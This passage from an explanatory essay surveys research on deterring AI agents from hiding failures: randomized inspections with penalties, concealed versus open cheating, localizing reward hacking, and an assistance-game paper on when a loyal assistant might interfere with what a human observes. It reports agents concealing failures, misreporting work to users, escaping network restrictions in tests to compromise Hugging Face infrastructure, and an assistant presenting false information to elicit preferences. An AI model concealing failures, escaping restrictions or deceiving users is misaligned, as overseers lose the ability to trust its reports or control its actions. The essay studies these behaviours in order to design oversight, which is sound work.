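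Occasional inspections can also deter, under conditions that Gans and Holden (2026) set out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* They start from the standard result in the economics of crime: a sanction deters if its expected size exceeds the gain, so a large sanction allows inspections to be rare. In the first CUDA case, suppose a developer inspects a share $a$ of episodes at random, gives the inspected ones their true score, and subtracts a further $F$ for a hidden failure. An uninspected hidden failure scores −2, an inspected one $-5-F$, and an open failure −4. Hiding stops paying when

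$$a\,(3 + F) > 2$$

With no extra penalty, the developer must inspect two-thirds of all episodes. A penalty of 20 reduces this to about 9%, and a penalty of 197 reduces it to 1%.

Gans and Holden find that rare inspections work for every type of agent only if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance which episodes will be inspected. The ghost-and-diamond gridworld violated the second condition because the agent knew which squares were under oversight. The first condition failed in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many agents already had the answers they needed but kept attacking other systems to defeat a check they expected on how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's grader did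 not include such a check.

If evidence can disappear, Gans and Holden recommend reducing the gain from the violation, for example by giving credit for stopping. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model based on natural selection. A penalty on detected cheating can restore honest effort on tasks that the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if concealment reduces the payoff by less than the penalty would and still yields more than honest work. When a task is impossible and cheating takes little effort, only near-certain detection deters concealment. Rewarding an honest report that the task cannot be solved does not always deter it. Many of the agents that misreported their work to users were facing impossible tasks.

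Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, drop the penalty. They apply the technique from the ghost-and-diamond gridworld to language models, so that after training they can remove what a model learned from flagged episodes. In small models with simple monitors, this could also prevent exploits that the monitor did not detect.

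Penalties can still help. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* provides three environments in which Qwen3-4B learns to exploit its reward, including a medical chat that rewards flattery. According to the summary by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, the best interventions brought the model close to one trained with no exploit available, although results varied between runs.

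### Does every loss of information deserve a penalty?

A monitor with a full view could go further and penalise anything that leaves the evaluator less informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that this would sometimes penalise a perfectly loyal assistant. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. In the paper's version, each also sees only part of the world.

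An action *interferes with observations* if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first without knowing the state. For example, a full log is more informative than the same log with lines removed, because a person with the full log could delete those lines.

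The equal-reward condition excludes some cases that resemble interference. A silent NumPy installation gives the user less information than a verbose one, but the user dislikes clutter, so the two differ in reward. Penalising silence would force the agent into overjustification.

An assistant that shares the human's goal is often more open. Suppose that a CUDA installation succeeds half of the time and logging is switched off. The human can then run an experiment, worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, whereas RLHF could teach it to hide them. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private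 information never needs to interfere with what the human observes, as long as the human also plays optimally.

They find three situations in which a loyal assistant does better by interfering.

An assistant may know something it has no way to tell the human. In one example, the human sees a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will not work with the other software. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The human, who takes the list at face value, then picks one that works.

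The assistant may also need to learn what the human wants. For example, a user chooses between two computers, both optimised for ordinary processors, and the assistant makes one look like it was built for graphics cards. The choice reveals a preference that the assistant can use when scheduling later jobs. This goes beyond withholding information, because the user sees something false.

Finally, more detail can lead people to make more mistakes. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, and a short summary only identifies the better setting. If the user follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, then with the summary they compare an expected value of 4 with 0 and earn an average of $4\,\sigma(4) = 3.93$. With the manual, they earn an average of $\tfrac12\,\sigma(1) + \tfrac12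 \cdot 7\,\sigma(7) = 3.86$, because the choice between 1 and 0 is easier to get wrong. The difference is small, and it depends on a model in which people err more when less is at stake.

Communication removes the first two incentives. If the assistant can send the human unlimited messages, some optimal policy never hides anything as a way to convey what it knows. If the human can also send messages, the assistant doesn't need to trick the human into revealing preferences either. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this is enough in practice, since messages take time and people may misunderstand them. Communication doesn't address the third incentive, which disappears only if the human stops making mistakes.

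Whether an action counts as interference also depends on whether the human knows the assistant's policy. A human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for whole policies as well, and prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids it. They don't call interference deception, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes.

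All these results assume an assistant that shares the human's goals, and a developer who trains an agent on a flawed reward cannot assume that. A list shortened to help the user looks the same as one shortened to hide a mistake, but a monitor can still tell them apart by what the agent discloses. An assistant that says it has removed the incompatible versions, and shows the full list on request, keeps all the benefit of filtering. An agent that hides a failed installation would gain nothing if it had to disclose what it hid. Emmons and colleagues similarly propose that future systems disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.
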